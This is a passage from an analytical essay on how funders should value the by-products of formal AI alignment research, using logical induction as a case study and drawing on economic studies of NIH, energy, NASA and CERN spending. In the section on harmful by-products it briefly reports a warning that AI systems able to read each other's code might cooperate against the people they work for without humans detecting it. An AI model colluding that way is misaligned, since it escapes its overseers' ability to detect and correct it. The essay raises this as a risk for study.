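The fifth step requires a probability, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Some estimate how likely a piece of work is to form part of the final solution to alignment, assuming someone finds one. Others would instead estimate the chance that later research uses the work.

The first measure keeps attention on the purpose of the research, but nobody knows what the final solution will look like, or whether there will be a single one. It also leaves out temporary help. Drugs that control HIV without curing it have been very valuable, and a method that kept AI systems safe for five years could be too. Scoring a by-product by its place in the final solution may also count the same value twice, because the sum for a grant already has a term for reaching the goal.

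Use in later research is easier to predict, because a reviewer can ask people in neighbouring fields what they need. As a measure, its main weakness is that a small group can score well only by using one another's results. It can also count a passing mention the same as a result that another proof depends on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for example, cites MIRI's work on embedded agency for the difficulty of modelling a predictor that is itself part of the world. That work helped identify the difficulty, but the later paper still had to deal with it.

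The chance of later use is the better measure of a by-product's value if the reviewer gives more weight to uses outside the original group and multiplies the chance of use by how much the later work would matter. Without that multiplication, a theorem that helps a hundred irrelevant papers would score higher than one that helps a single important paper.

### How logical induction works

Logical induction is a good test case for this. It is one of the best-known results in agent foundations, a favourable review of it preceded a 2017 grant to MIRI, and other researchers have had ten years to use it.

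*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory cannot answer this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

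Their answer resembles a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so 50 cents means 50%. A slow theorem-proving program publishes new theorems day by day. The traders are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. Each must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

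Suppose a share in a statement costs 45 cents and a share in its negation costs 35 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and receive $1 whichever is true, making 20 cents without knowing anything about the statement. The market may make a few such mistakes, but it must not keep making them. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit, counting every outcome that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. Prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them.

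Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it combines the orders of a growing list of traders, limiting each trader to a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders can make only a tiny profit. The list eventually includes every efficient trader, and because the tiny profits add up to a finite amount, none of them can exploit the market.

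Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. One example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, which guarantees that suitable prices exist. This also lets the market assign sensible prices to statements about its own prices, though such self-reference usually leads to paradox.

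Many good properties follow from this one rule. Prices settle in the long run and become logically consistent. If an efficient program can list an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each day's theorem close to $1 on that day, often long before anyone could prove it. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the market eventually gives each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10%.

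Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow and doesn't select which questions to work on. They also proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price will stay close to $1. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable. It would calculate the day for that statement, then wait for either a proof or a later price too low for a theorem. Logicians have long known that no computer can decide provability in general.

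### What later research took from it

MIRI pursued logical induction as a step towards its goal of describing how an AI should reason. The by-products of logical induction are its contributions to other research. A reviewer should count the 2016 paper and the shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), as one output.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped, among other things, that logical inductors could replace the all-knowing reasoners in game theory and economics. This does not work directly for decisions, as Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. An agent could try to use a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the best expected result, but it would need to know what would happen if it took actions that it will not take. If it wrongly expects an action to turn out badly, it may never try it, and so never discover the mistake.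 Trying actions at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want their theory to require it.

They kept the competition among efficient programs but changed what the programs compete over. Each program recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent holds an auction in which each program bids its promised reward, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A program that promises too much soon runs short of money.

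The theory gives sensible answers where a perfect reasoner runs into a contradiction. Suppose an agent can take half a point for certain or choose a box that contains one point only if the agent's program doesn't choose it. A perfect reasoner would know which option it would choose and would then prefer the other. An agent that follows the theory tries the box, finds it empty and learns to take the half point.

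The work is somewhat relevant to AI safety, because future AI systems may have to deal with others that can predict them. When such agents play one another, they can settle on any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theorem does little to help a designer get mutual cooperation. Levine suggests a more direct use for logical induction: an AI that meets an unfamiliar program could use it to estimate whether the program will cooperate, before the AI can prove that it will or won't.

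*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to practical use. It treats a language model's probabilities as prices and looks for small sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against them. For example, if a model gives the same claim different probabilities in two question formats, a trader could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, bets like this, or bets on a claim and its negation, gained up to 0.15 per unit staked.

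Dragonevskiy then trained models against such a trader. The profit available from negations fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative probabilities. Adding a term that rewarded well-calibrated answers fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task. A run without the trader showed that the extra term alone reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, while the improvement across question formats came from the trader.

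Models that give consistent answers would be easier to oversee, but the training did nothing to stop models from stating false facts, and a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. Logical induction also deserves only part of the credit. Dragonevskiy borrows its idea of limited traders, but the use of guaranteed losses to test beliefs goes back to the 1930s, and other researchers had already measured language models' inconsistency in this older way. Most of the measurement would probably have happened without MIRI. The training method is more plausibly a result of logical induction, though it also drew on other earlier work.

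Kusum's paper relies less on logical induction. It studies an ideal predictor that can learn a rule about part of a sequence, such as "every second bit repeats the one before", even if no program could generate the rest of the sequence. Solomonoff's original theory can fail to learn this rule. Kusum borrows one definition from logical induction, a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and compares the two theories' results on calibration. Most of the work depends on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that programs can query about other programs using the same device. Reflective oracles also came from agent foundations research, in 2015, so this paper is better evidence for that wider agenda than for logical induction.

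Logical induction's influence on other work is harder to value. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic, and *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) cites it as evidence that markets are useful for modelling reasoners with limited computing power. Both papers show respect for logical induction, but a reviewer would need to know what the researchers did differently because of it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), part of the work that led to ARC's mechanistic estimators, takes a different approach to a similar question. A logical inductor relies on methods that have done well in the past, whereas ARC wants estimates that follow from an argument about the particular case, so ARC's method draws little on logical induction.

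*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that, for many practical purposes, the theory lacked an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and useful estimates of how much computing a task would need. A theory with both could help people predict, before building an AI system, what it would be able to do.

Some people who might have used logical induction seem not to have noticed it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable method can both obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. They end by saying they are unsure how to define a computable probability that learns logically. Logical induction is one answer, since its prices are computable every day and become consistent only in the long run, but they do not cite it. They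 might not be satisfied with it, because they object to methods that eventually reach the right probability but give a user no way to know how close the current estimate is.

Their paper is evidence of limited uptake. It also suggests that the idea had high counterfactual value, because specialists were still looking for something like it ten years after MIRI published it. A reviewer might therefore give MIRI a lot of credit if they ask only whether logical induction would have appeared anyway, but should give much less after asking who used it and for what. The later works above drew on logical induction for a way of thinking about limited reasoners, a definition and a warning about decisions. They include one set of experiments on small language models and some theory that may help AI systems cooperate, but none uses logical induction to make a deployed system safer.

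### What AI-written proofs do to the price

Computers already write some of the proofs that formal agendas need. Levine reports that by September 2026 Duclaux and colleagues had automated the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, so a funder would gain little by paying a mathematician to write each one. The same could happen with harder theorems. If a funder had paid a team in 2025 to prove the second assumption in ARC's prime-factor example, and an AI system had proved a far more general result a year later, the funding would have given mathematicians the theorem only a year sooner.

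This changes the third step of the crediting procedure, because the value of an early proof depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for it. Suppose a theorem is worth 1 unit a year to the people who use it. Proving it now is worth 10 units if mathematicians would otherwise have needed ten more years, but only 0.5 if an AI system would have proved it in six months.

The same goes for software that an AI could soon write. Ben credited the certification team with being two years ahead of its rivals. If AI reduces that lead to six months, the value of the by-products falls from 1.6 to 0.4 and that of the whole grant from 0.7 to −0.5.

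A good definition or question may keep more of its value than a proof, because someone has to decide what to prove. Since at least 1950, researchers had been listing properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have, and logical induction's main contribution was a single rule from which many of them follow. Given that rule, a modern AI could probably prove many of the consequences quickly, but it is less clear that it would have proposed the rule.

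Levine gives the example of a mathematician who asks an AI tool to prove an inequality and receives a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. The proof checker accepts it because it checks only whether the proof is valid and cannot detect the mismatch. In AI safety, the same mistake would be proving that a system satisfies a definition of "safe" that leaves out something important.

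Levine also lists open problems that a mathematician with no background in AI safety could attempt. One is to find what length of proof a time-limited version of FairBot must be able to find before two copies will cooperate. Engineers could use a good answer to work out how much computing power such cooperation needs. A problem stated this clearly is also a good one to give to an AI, so a funder should hesitate before paying for three years of human work on it and may get better value by paying someone to find the next problem.

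This argument has limits. AI systems may also learn to propose good definitions, in which case definitions too will take less effort to produce. A theorem can also keep its value if nobody would have thought to ask an AI for it, though most of the credit then belongs to the question. And definitions are harder to judge than proofs. A computer can check a proof quickly, but people can still disagree after ten years about what logical induction is worth. To help judge a new definition before paying for a long project based on it, a funder could ask an AI system to work out the definition's consequences and look for cases where it gives absurd results.

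### By-products that do harm

Results that improve safety can also create danger, and the FairBot theorem may do both. If AI systems can read one another's code and cooperate, they may also cooperate against the people they work for, and Levine warns that humans might be unable to detect this.

Research that speeds up AI capabilities needs the same counterfactual test as research that helps. If a result lets companies build a more powerful system a month earlier, the harm is that others have a month less to prepare for it. Researchers who want to do the work have a reason to say that the companies would have found the result anyway. They may be right, but someone without a stake in the project should make that estimate.

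A formal result can also make people feel safer than they are. Dragonevskiy proposes defining how well a model understands its words by the absence of profitable bets. The most consistent models in the experiments, which had 7 billion parameters, were also almost completely confident about most questions, and Dragonevskiy warns that part of their apparent consistency came from this overconfidence. A buyer who saw only a good score for "understanding" could easily trust such a model too much.

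Suppose this kind of false assurance accounts for all of the 0.2 that the foundation's table gives for the certification system's harms. There might be a 5% chance that a company relies on a certificate that covers the wrong property, with a loss of 4 units if it does:

**5% × 4 = 0.2**

If the chance were 30%, the harm would be 1.2 and the value of the grant would fall from 0.7 to −0.3. The reviewer also has to make the same assumptions about adoption when estimating the benefits and the harms, because engineers who never adopt the software get no benefit from it and cannot be misled by it.

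An agenda can also draw talented people away from better work. The last term of the sum already includes this loss, so listing it under harms as well would count it twice.

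## What other fields show about the size of by-products

Ben's figure of 1.6 for the certification system depends on guesses about who uses research and how often. Economists have measured both in fields with far more money and better records than AI alignment. Their main difficulty is that funders favour promising subjects, which would have produced some inventions anyway. The best studies avoid this problem by studying funding that went to one subject instead of another more or less by accident.

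### Medical grants and drug patents

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues identified chance differences in funding that arise from the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for over a quarter of American medical research. About 180 committees, each expert in one area of science, rank the applications they receive. Institutes devoted to particular diseases then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, whether an application is funded depends partly on which others its committee happened to see, so two subjects with equally good applications can receive different amounts.

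Suppose cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer grant applications close to the cut-off, each for $2 million. If luck alone decided which half were funded, each subject would get $5 million on average. If two applications succeed in cell signalling and three in tumour physiology, cell signalling gets $1 million less than that average and tumour physiology gets $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues used such differences to compare what happened in lucky and unlucky subjects, with data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012.

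An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The count includes companies that never cited NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if public money had only replaced the companies' own research. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to a little over five. A second method, which used ordinary changes in funding and allowed for trends in each disease and each science, gave an estimate of 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error.

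Patents on the funded disease are close to what an institute wanted, so the by-products here are the patents on other diseases. For example, the cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results might help people who study how tissue regenerates. There were at least as many patents on other diseases as on the funded one, so counting only the latter would have missed about half the output. Separate calculations gave 1.4 extra patents for the funded disease and 2.2 for others, though these do not add up exactly to the total.

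The same data show how much double counting can matter. A typical patent cites 14 publications, often from several research areas. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the credit for each patent among the areas it drew on, $10 million produced about 2.5 patents that cited the funded research. When they gave every area full credit, they got 18.4.

By one of their calculations, $10 million of grants leads to about $23 million in drug sales. They declined to give a rate of return, because a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little, and because sales don't capture the benefit to patients or the value of research that can't be patented.

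### Energy grants and the firms that did not get them

The US Department of Energy gives small companies between $150,000 and $1 million to invent things it has asked for. Some states add between 25% and 100% to any award a local company wins, without judging the project again. Technologies that interested companies in those states therefore received extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used this to estimate what the extra money produced. They compared the wording of the department's requests with that of patents in about 10,000 technical categories, so they could count a later patent even if it didn't mention the grant.

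Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that every $1 million in grants led to 2.94 patents, of which the recipients filed 0.75, so other companies or inventors produced about three patents for each one filed by a recipient. Only 37% of the patents closely matched what the department awarding the grants had asked for. One recipient, Subsurface Insights, started with a grant to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in aquifers. Myers adds that tracing the grants' influence through citations would have missed about half the spillovers.

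These numbers depend heavily on which patents count as related to a grant. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* gives results from an earlier version of the analysis, limited to patents from the United States, under three definitions:

| | Strict match | Medium match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per patent, recipients only | $3.52m | $1.27m | $1.05m |
| Cost per patent, all US inventors | $2.31m | $0.45m | $0.30m |
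| Patents by others for each recipient patent | 0.51 | 1.82 | 2.53 |

For every two patents by grant recipients, there is one by somebody else under the strict definition and five under the loose definition. The grants and patent records are the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference in by-products comes from the choice of definition.

The earlier analysis also found that for each patent a recipient produced, inventors outside the recipients' states produced 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in the funded technologies. They may have left the field to publicly funded rivals. A well-funded alignment team could discourage other researchers from working on its problem in the same way, and a list of the team's achievements would not show this loss.

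### The race to the Moon

The American space programme has a much better reputation for by-products than either of these schemes. At its height NASA received over 0.7% of US national income and employed more than 400,000 people, mostly through contractors. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how the programme affected manufacturing. NASA chose companies that were already good at what it needed, so simply comparing places with and without contracts would have overstated the programme's effect. Instead, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to list the technologies that space travel required. They then used American patents from before the space race to find which industries in which counties had already worked on those technologies, and followed those industries' growth until 1992.

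Industries that benefited from NASA's spending grew by 35 to 50%, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with the two economists. But other industries in the same county gained little, as did neighbouring counties, and the companies that grew did not become noticeably more productive. Each dollar of spending added about $0.30 to local output, at most half the $0.60 to $0.80 that Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives for government spending in general.

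The $0.30 estimate is less certain than it looks, because Kantor and Whalley (2023), a working paper released two years before the article, put it at about $1.60. In both versions, the wider technological benefits were too small to detect. However, the data cover only manufacturing in large urban counties and leave out universities, NASA's own laboratories and other countries. A study of the whole United States over 70 years, described in Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, would capture more. It found that increases in government research funding tended to precede growth in the number of researchers and, eventually, faster productivity growth. That is encouraging for research funding as a whole, but it doesn't show which programmes were responsible.

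Kantor explains the weak result by arguing that the Moon programme combined existing ideas quickly and added little basic knowledge. Consistent with this, Dyevre (2024) finds that publicly funded research brings large benefits to private companies, and that patents from such research are more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications. If Kantor is right, agent foundations should yield more by-products per pound than a large engineering project like the certification system, because agent foundations researchers are at least trying to find new basic ideas. However, Kantor proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it rests largely on one programme.

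Whalley's simpler lesson is to ask how much one values completing the mission. For the certification system, that would mean applying Ana's standard and turning the grant down.

### A collider valued without its discoveries

Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to discover how matter behaves at very high energies. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) used its by-products to judge whether it was worth the money, and put no value on what it might discover. Forte, a theoretical physicist, explained in Symmetry's *The value of basic research* that "the main goal is priceless and therefore has no price attached".

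Florio and colleagues counted benefits to four groups:

- Scientists gain publications.
- Students and young researchers gain skills, which the analysis values by the extra pay they can expect over their careers.
- Companies that supply CERN learn from the work and earn more elsewhere, and other organisations use its software.
- The public visits the site and follows the research in the media.

The analysis also includes what taxpayers would be willing to pay for the collider to exist, even if they never use anything that comes from it. The analysis covers 1993 to 2025 and discounts later benefits by 3% a year. Most inputs are uncertain, so a computer picks a value for each at random from a plausible range, adds up the costs and benefits, and repeats this many times. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015), an earlier and shorter version, benefits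 exceeded costs in 92% of runs, by about €3 billion on average.

Later studies of this kind have been just as favourable. Giffoni (2022) gives a 94% chance that an upgrade to the LHC will be worth its cost, mainly because of training and benefits to suppliers. For the much larger collider that may follow it, *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) reports an estimate that measurable benefits will exceed costs by 35%.

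The 92% accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but it holds only if the list of benefits is right and each benefit has been valued in the right way. The list of risks was also open to question. *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture* aims to improve the original analysis by adding the risk of accidents. That risk is real, since an electrical fault in 2008 shut down the LHC for more than a year.

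A bigger weakness is the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People who train at CERN were very able before they arrived, and many would have earned high salaries after a doctorate somewhere else. If the estimate of their extra pay does not fully allow for this, it includes money they would have earned anyway. A surplus of €3 billion also means only that the LHC was better than not spending the money, not that it was better than spending the same sum on other laboratories, which would also have trained students and bought equipment.

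The analysis may also count part of the collider's goal as a by-product. It includes what taxpayers say they would pay for a collider they will never use, and part of what they want is presumably the discoveries. Leaving that item out would make the analysis a purer test of by-products and its result less favourable.

Under Florio and colleagues' method, a collider that searched for new particles at the wrong energy would have scored almost as well as one that searched at the right energy, provided that it trained as many students and bought as many magnets. They intended the method to complement scientific judgement, and it does no harm when used that way. A foundation that applied it alone to alignment would favour whichever agenda employed the most people, even if every expert thought that agenda was mistaken.

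### Three formal programmes that missed their aims

Some research programmes in logic and early AI resemble formal alignment agendas more closely. Nobody has measured those programmes' by-products the way Azoulay and colleagues measured patents, so the evidence is historical.

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms, and to prove by simple, finite reasoning that the axioms would never lead to a contradiction. He also wanted a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any given statement follows from the axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that the first aim was impossible. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, there are statements the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, and they cannot prove their own consistency. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately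 proved that the mechanical procedure was impossible. Turing first had to define "mechanical procedure", and the imaginary machine he invented to do so became a foundation of computer science.

Hilbert's programme could fail this productively because he had stated his questions so exactly. Nobody could have refuted a general wish for firmer foundations. It is harder to say how much credit the programme deserves. Church published his answer a little before Turing, and Emil Post described a very similar machine in the same year, so the idea would soon have appeared without Turing. But Church and Turing were both answering Hilbert's question, so the programme deserves more credit for the result than either of their papers alone. Historians still disagree about how much Turing's paper influenced the engineers who built the first electronic computers.

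Japan's Fifth Generation project cost far more, with the trade ministry spending over ¥50 billion. The ministry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that would use many processors at once, reason by logical deduction, and talk with people in ordinary language. The engineers built parallel machines and new programming languages for them, and a theorem-proving program from the project settled some open questions in algebra. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the special hardware, and the project never produced a machine that could hold a conversation. Its largest effect may have been abroad, where it alarmed governments and companies into starting rival programmes.

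In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project at a research consortium of American companies in Texas. His team set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand in formal logic, including facts as obvious as that people stop buying groceries when they die. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading. The team wrote millions of these statements over the next four decades, but Cyc never learned the rest. Language models have since learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text. The project produced some commercial systems and a partial version of Cyc that outside researchers could use. It also trained people, including Ramanathan Guha, who later helped create standards that websites use to label information for search engines.

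Hilbert's programme cost far less than the other two and had the most valuable by-products. This would be encouraging for formal alignment researchers if it were typical, but it may not be.

### Why famous by-products cannot give a rate

Hilbert's programme probably isn't typical of failed programmes, because people remember it largely for what came out of it. Treating it as typical would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough, or did well enough, to be noticed. A mathematical programme that missed its aim and produced nothing useful leaves a few unread papers, and nobody puts it in a history of computing. Suppose five failed programmes produced valuable by-products. A funder who knows only about those five can't work out the chance of a valuable by-product, which would be one in four if there were 20 failures in all and one in 400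 if there were 2,000.

Cyc and the Fifth Generation project disappointed people, but they are famous because they were large and ambitious, so they provide little evidence about the small projects that make up most of the field.

In the NIH data, 42% of company patents on approved drugs cite NIH-funded research, but fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited by such a patent even after twenty years. The first figure makes the grants look like a very good source of drugs, but it counts back from drugs that succeeded. A funder deciding on a new grant needs the second figure, because the funder doesn't yet know which grants will succeed.

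To estimate how often formal research produces by-products, someone would have to start with a list made before the results were known, such as every grant that one agency made in mathematical logic in 1985. They would then trace what came of each grant, including the unremarkable ones. The work would be tedious, but it would cost much less than most of the programmes it could inform.

### What carries over to alignment

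The medical figures can at least test Ben's estimate. He gave the certification team an 80% chance of finishing its software and engineers a 50% chance of adopting it, or 40% overall. That is very close to the 43% of NIH grants that produced a publication cited by some patent. But a citation is a weak kind of use, and Ben assumed that the software would be worth 2 units a year, twice the total value of the foundation's next-best grant. A result that important is more like an approved drug. With a 5% chance in place of 40%, the sum becomes:

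**5% × 2 units a year × 2 years = 0.2**

The foundation should then reject the grant, even if it would do no harm. The comparison is too harsh on Ben in one respect, since software does not have to pass clinical trials. The right figure is probably between 5% and 40%, and the team should have to explain why its own chances are near the top of that range. None of these studies compares what applicants promised with what they delivered, so none directly shows how much to discount a forecast.

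Most of the benefit from the energy grants went to people who had not received one, and many of them left no citation. A reviewer who judges logical induction by the papers that cite it may therefore be missing some of its uses. But it would be wrong to double the total to correct for this, because inventors in the energy industry have commercial reasons to use an idea without mentioning its source, while academics who write about reasoning under uncertainty usually have reasons to cite one another.

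Wide use of a by-product can also reduce safety. Azoulay and colleagues could reasonably treat another drug patent as good news, but AI companies may be eager to use a by-product because it makes their models more powerful, and each use would be counted as a success. Economic growth has the same problem as a measure, because a formal agenda could create a profitable new industry and still make the world less safe.

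The size of the field matters as well. Thousands of companies look for medical research results to develop. Formal alignment has a few dozen groups at most, and a theorem can go unused for years because nobody outside them has read it. A small funder also can't depend on averages as much. If each grant independently has a 5% chance of an important by-product, a funder who makes ten grants has a 60% chance of getting none. The NIH, with its tens of thousands of grants, can rely on the average.

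By-products of alignment research may also have a deadline. Unlike a drug, which still cures people if it arrives ten years late, a method for checking AI systems may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Within ten years, only 20% of the NIH grants made between 1980 and 1985 had led to research that a patent used. For grants made in the early 1990s the figure was nearly 40%, so by-products were arriving faster, but still slowly by the standards of AI.

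Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will change so much before the certification team finishes that nobody will need its software or certificates. The expected values of the grant's goal, by-products and harms then all fall by 30%, and their total falls from 1.7 to 1.19. If the best alternative is a quick project that still yields 1.0, the certification system's advantage falls from 0.7 to 0.19. Long-term work on basic theory would lose more, because it takes longer to become useful.

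AI could also shorten the wait before a theorem is put to use. Much of the delay in medicine comes from experiments and trials, but a theorem often goes unused because the right person has never heard of it. An AI system that has read the whole literature could connect an obscure result with a new problem in minutes. That would help old theorems as much as new ones, so it is a stronger reason to write up formal work clearly than to fund more of it.

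## Combining goals and by-products across a portfolio

A funder with several grants can judge them as a portfolio, where the value of each grant depends on what the others already cover. Researchers sometimes call an agenda part of a portfolio to defend it when it will probably fail. They use the term to make two different arguments, only one of which involves by-products.

The first argument is for funding different routes to the same goal, so that one of them may work. A foundation that backs ten independent agendas, each with a 10% chance of making advanced AI safe, has about a 65% chance of at least one success. The second argument is for funding projects for their combined by-products, whether or not any project succeeds. If each of ten projects costs one unit and reliably yields software and trained people worth 1.2 units, the foundation gains two units overall even if every project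 misses its goal.

Ana, who counts only goals, can accept the first argument. She would judge the portfolio by the chance that at least one of the ten agendas succeeds, and would call it a failure if none did. Ben needs the second argument. A researcher who says "we are one bet among many" is making the first argument, so they should still give the funder an estimate of their agenda's chance of success.

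### Covering different assumptions

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, applied the first argument to MIRI. Because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, Krakovna wanted research teams to start from different assumptions about it. People who expected it to resemble current systems could test those systems, and the rest could work from first principles, as MIRI did. Researchers also disagreed about whether to define a safety concept directly or let a system learn it from human feedback, and whether to plan for a single unified agent or many separately trained parts.

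Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so Krakovna thought its work was quite useful despite the controversy about it.

This is a good reason to look for gaps, but a funder can't use it to work out what a gap is worth. An assumption with a 1% chance of being true and one with a 30% chance both count as covered once somebody works on them. Krakovna listed several other neglected assumptions, including that advanced AI would consist of many modules, so being unusual did not by itself put MIRI ahead of other candidates. The value of a gap can also change. Now that the most capable systems are neural networks, research that assumes advanced AI will be something else covers a less likely future than it did in 2017. ARC covers a different gap, because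 its researchers assume that advanced AI will be a neural network but that testing it will not be enough.

Krakovna mentioned the idea of grant-makers filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among the good ones by lottery. This would protect agendas that reviewers find odd but competent, though it would do less for agendas they had already filtered out.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 essay, lists eight conditions that Google's plan for safe AI depends on. It calls for sets of actions in which the second works even if the first one's condition is false, and the third works even if the conditions for both of the others are false. This is a useful requirement for a portfolio of research agendas, since each agenda should work in circumstances where the others fail, not merely differ from them.

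Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described a similar approach in 2023, with the company's research spread across scenarios in which safety is easy, difficult or practically impossible. Part of the research was meant to find out which scenario is real. In the worst one, the company's methods would fail, and it would use that failure as evidence for halting the development of advanced AI. A funder can count such evidence as part of the goal rather than a by-product if the researchers named it in advance, as Anthropic did.

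### Kitcher's division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how many researchers should work on the less promising approach. He imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so all the chemists use X-rays, and they have still not found the structure. The group should have had some of them build models.

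Kitcher gave each method a curve that shows its chance of success with n researchers:

**chance = p × (1 − e^(−kn))**

Here p is the highest chance the method could ever have, and k is how quickly it responds to extra researchers. Each additional person helps, but by less than the one before. If N researchers are available and both methods have the same k, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

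**n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k**

For example, suppose 40 researchers can choose between methods with ceilings of 30% and 10%, and k is 0.1. The formula assigns about 25 people to the better method and 15 to the other, which gives the group a 35% chance of success. If all 40 used the better method, the chance would be 29%. With only ten researchers, however, all of them should use the better method, because it would still have plenty of easy progress left. Whether to fund a weaker method therefore depends on how many people are already working on the stronger one.

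The chemists might also divide themselves for selfish reasons. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist may then prefer a less promising method with fewer rivals. With the numbers above, self-interested chemists would settle at 36 on the better method and four on the other, giving the group a 32% chance of success. That recovers about half of what the group loses when everyone chooses the same method. In alignment, this incentive to spread out may be weak, because most jobs are in empirical work and there is no obvious prize for a theorem that no company uses, so a funder may have to provide one.

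Kitcher's historical examples support the same point. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, but a few geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought this was better for geology. Since those geologists turned out to be right, the example may owe some of its appeal to hindsight. His other example is more convincing because it involves a scientist who was wrong. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, long after most of them had given it up. Kitcher still thought it "no bad thing" that somebody gave the theory every last chance. In both cases he was judging by the goal of finding the true theory.

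Two of Kitcher's assumptions are hard to apply to AI safety. The first is that people can recognise a correct answer when they see it. A company with two safety methods may not be able to tell which one works until it has built something dangerous, and it could choose the wrong one. The second is that someone knows how each approach's chance of success changes with the effort put into it. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes how he and Ryan Muldoon criticised Kitcher's model and proposed treating research approaches as points in a landscape that scientists discover only by exploring it. On that view, an early grant to a formal agenda is partly a way to learn whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

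### Hits-based giving

Kitcher's chemists all want the same thing, but a funder can also spread money over unrelated goals. Holden Karnofsky described this approach in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, which called it "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths has the same expected value as one that would certainly prevent 500. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough. Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to much larger harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

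Hits-based giving depends on the goal more heavily than ordinary grant-making does, although some people take it as permission to fund research without asking whether it will work. A few successes have to make up for all the failures, and the failures in Karnofsky's example accomplish nothing. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, states in *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of Karnofsky's essay, that it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It also lists its grants for gene-drive technology, which could help control malaria, among the bets that have not yet succeeded. The grants "advanced the science" but have not saved lives. Ben would have counted the scientific advance as a return.

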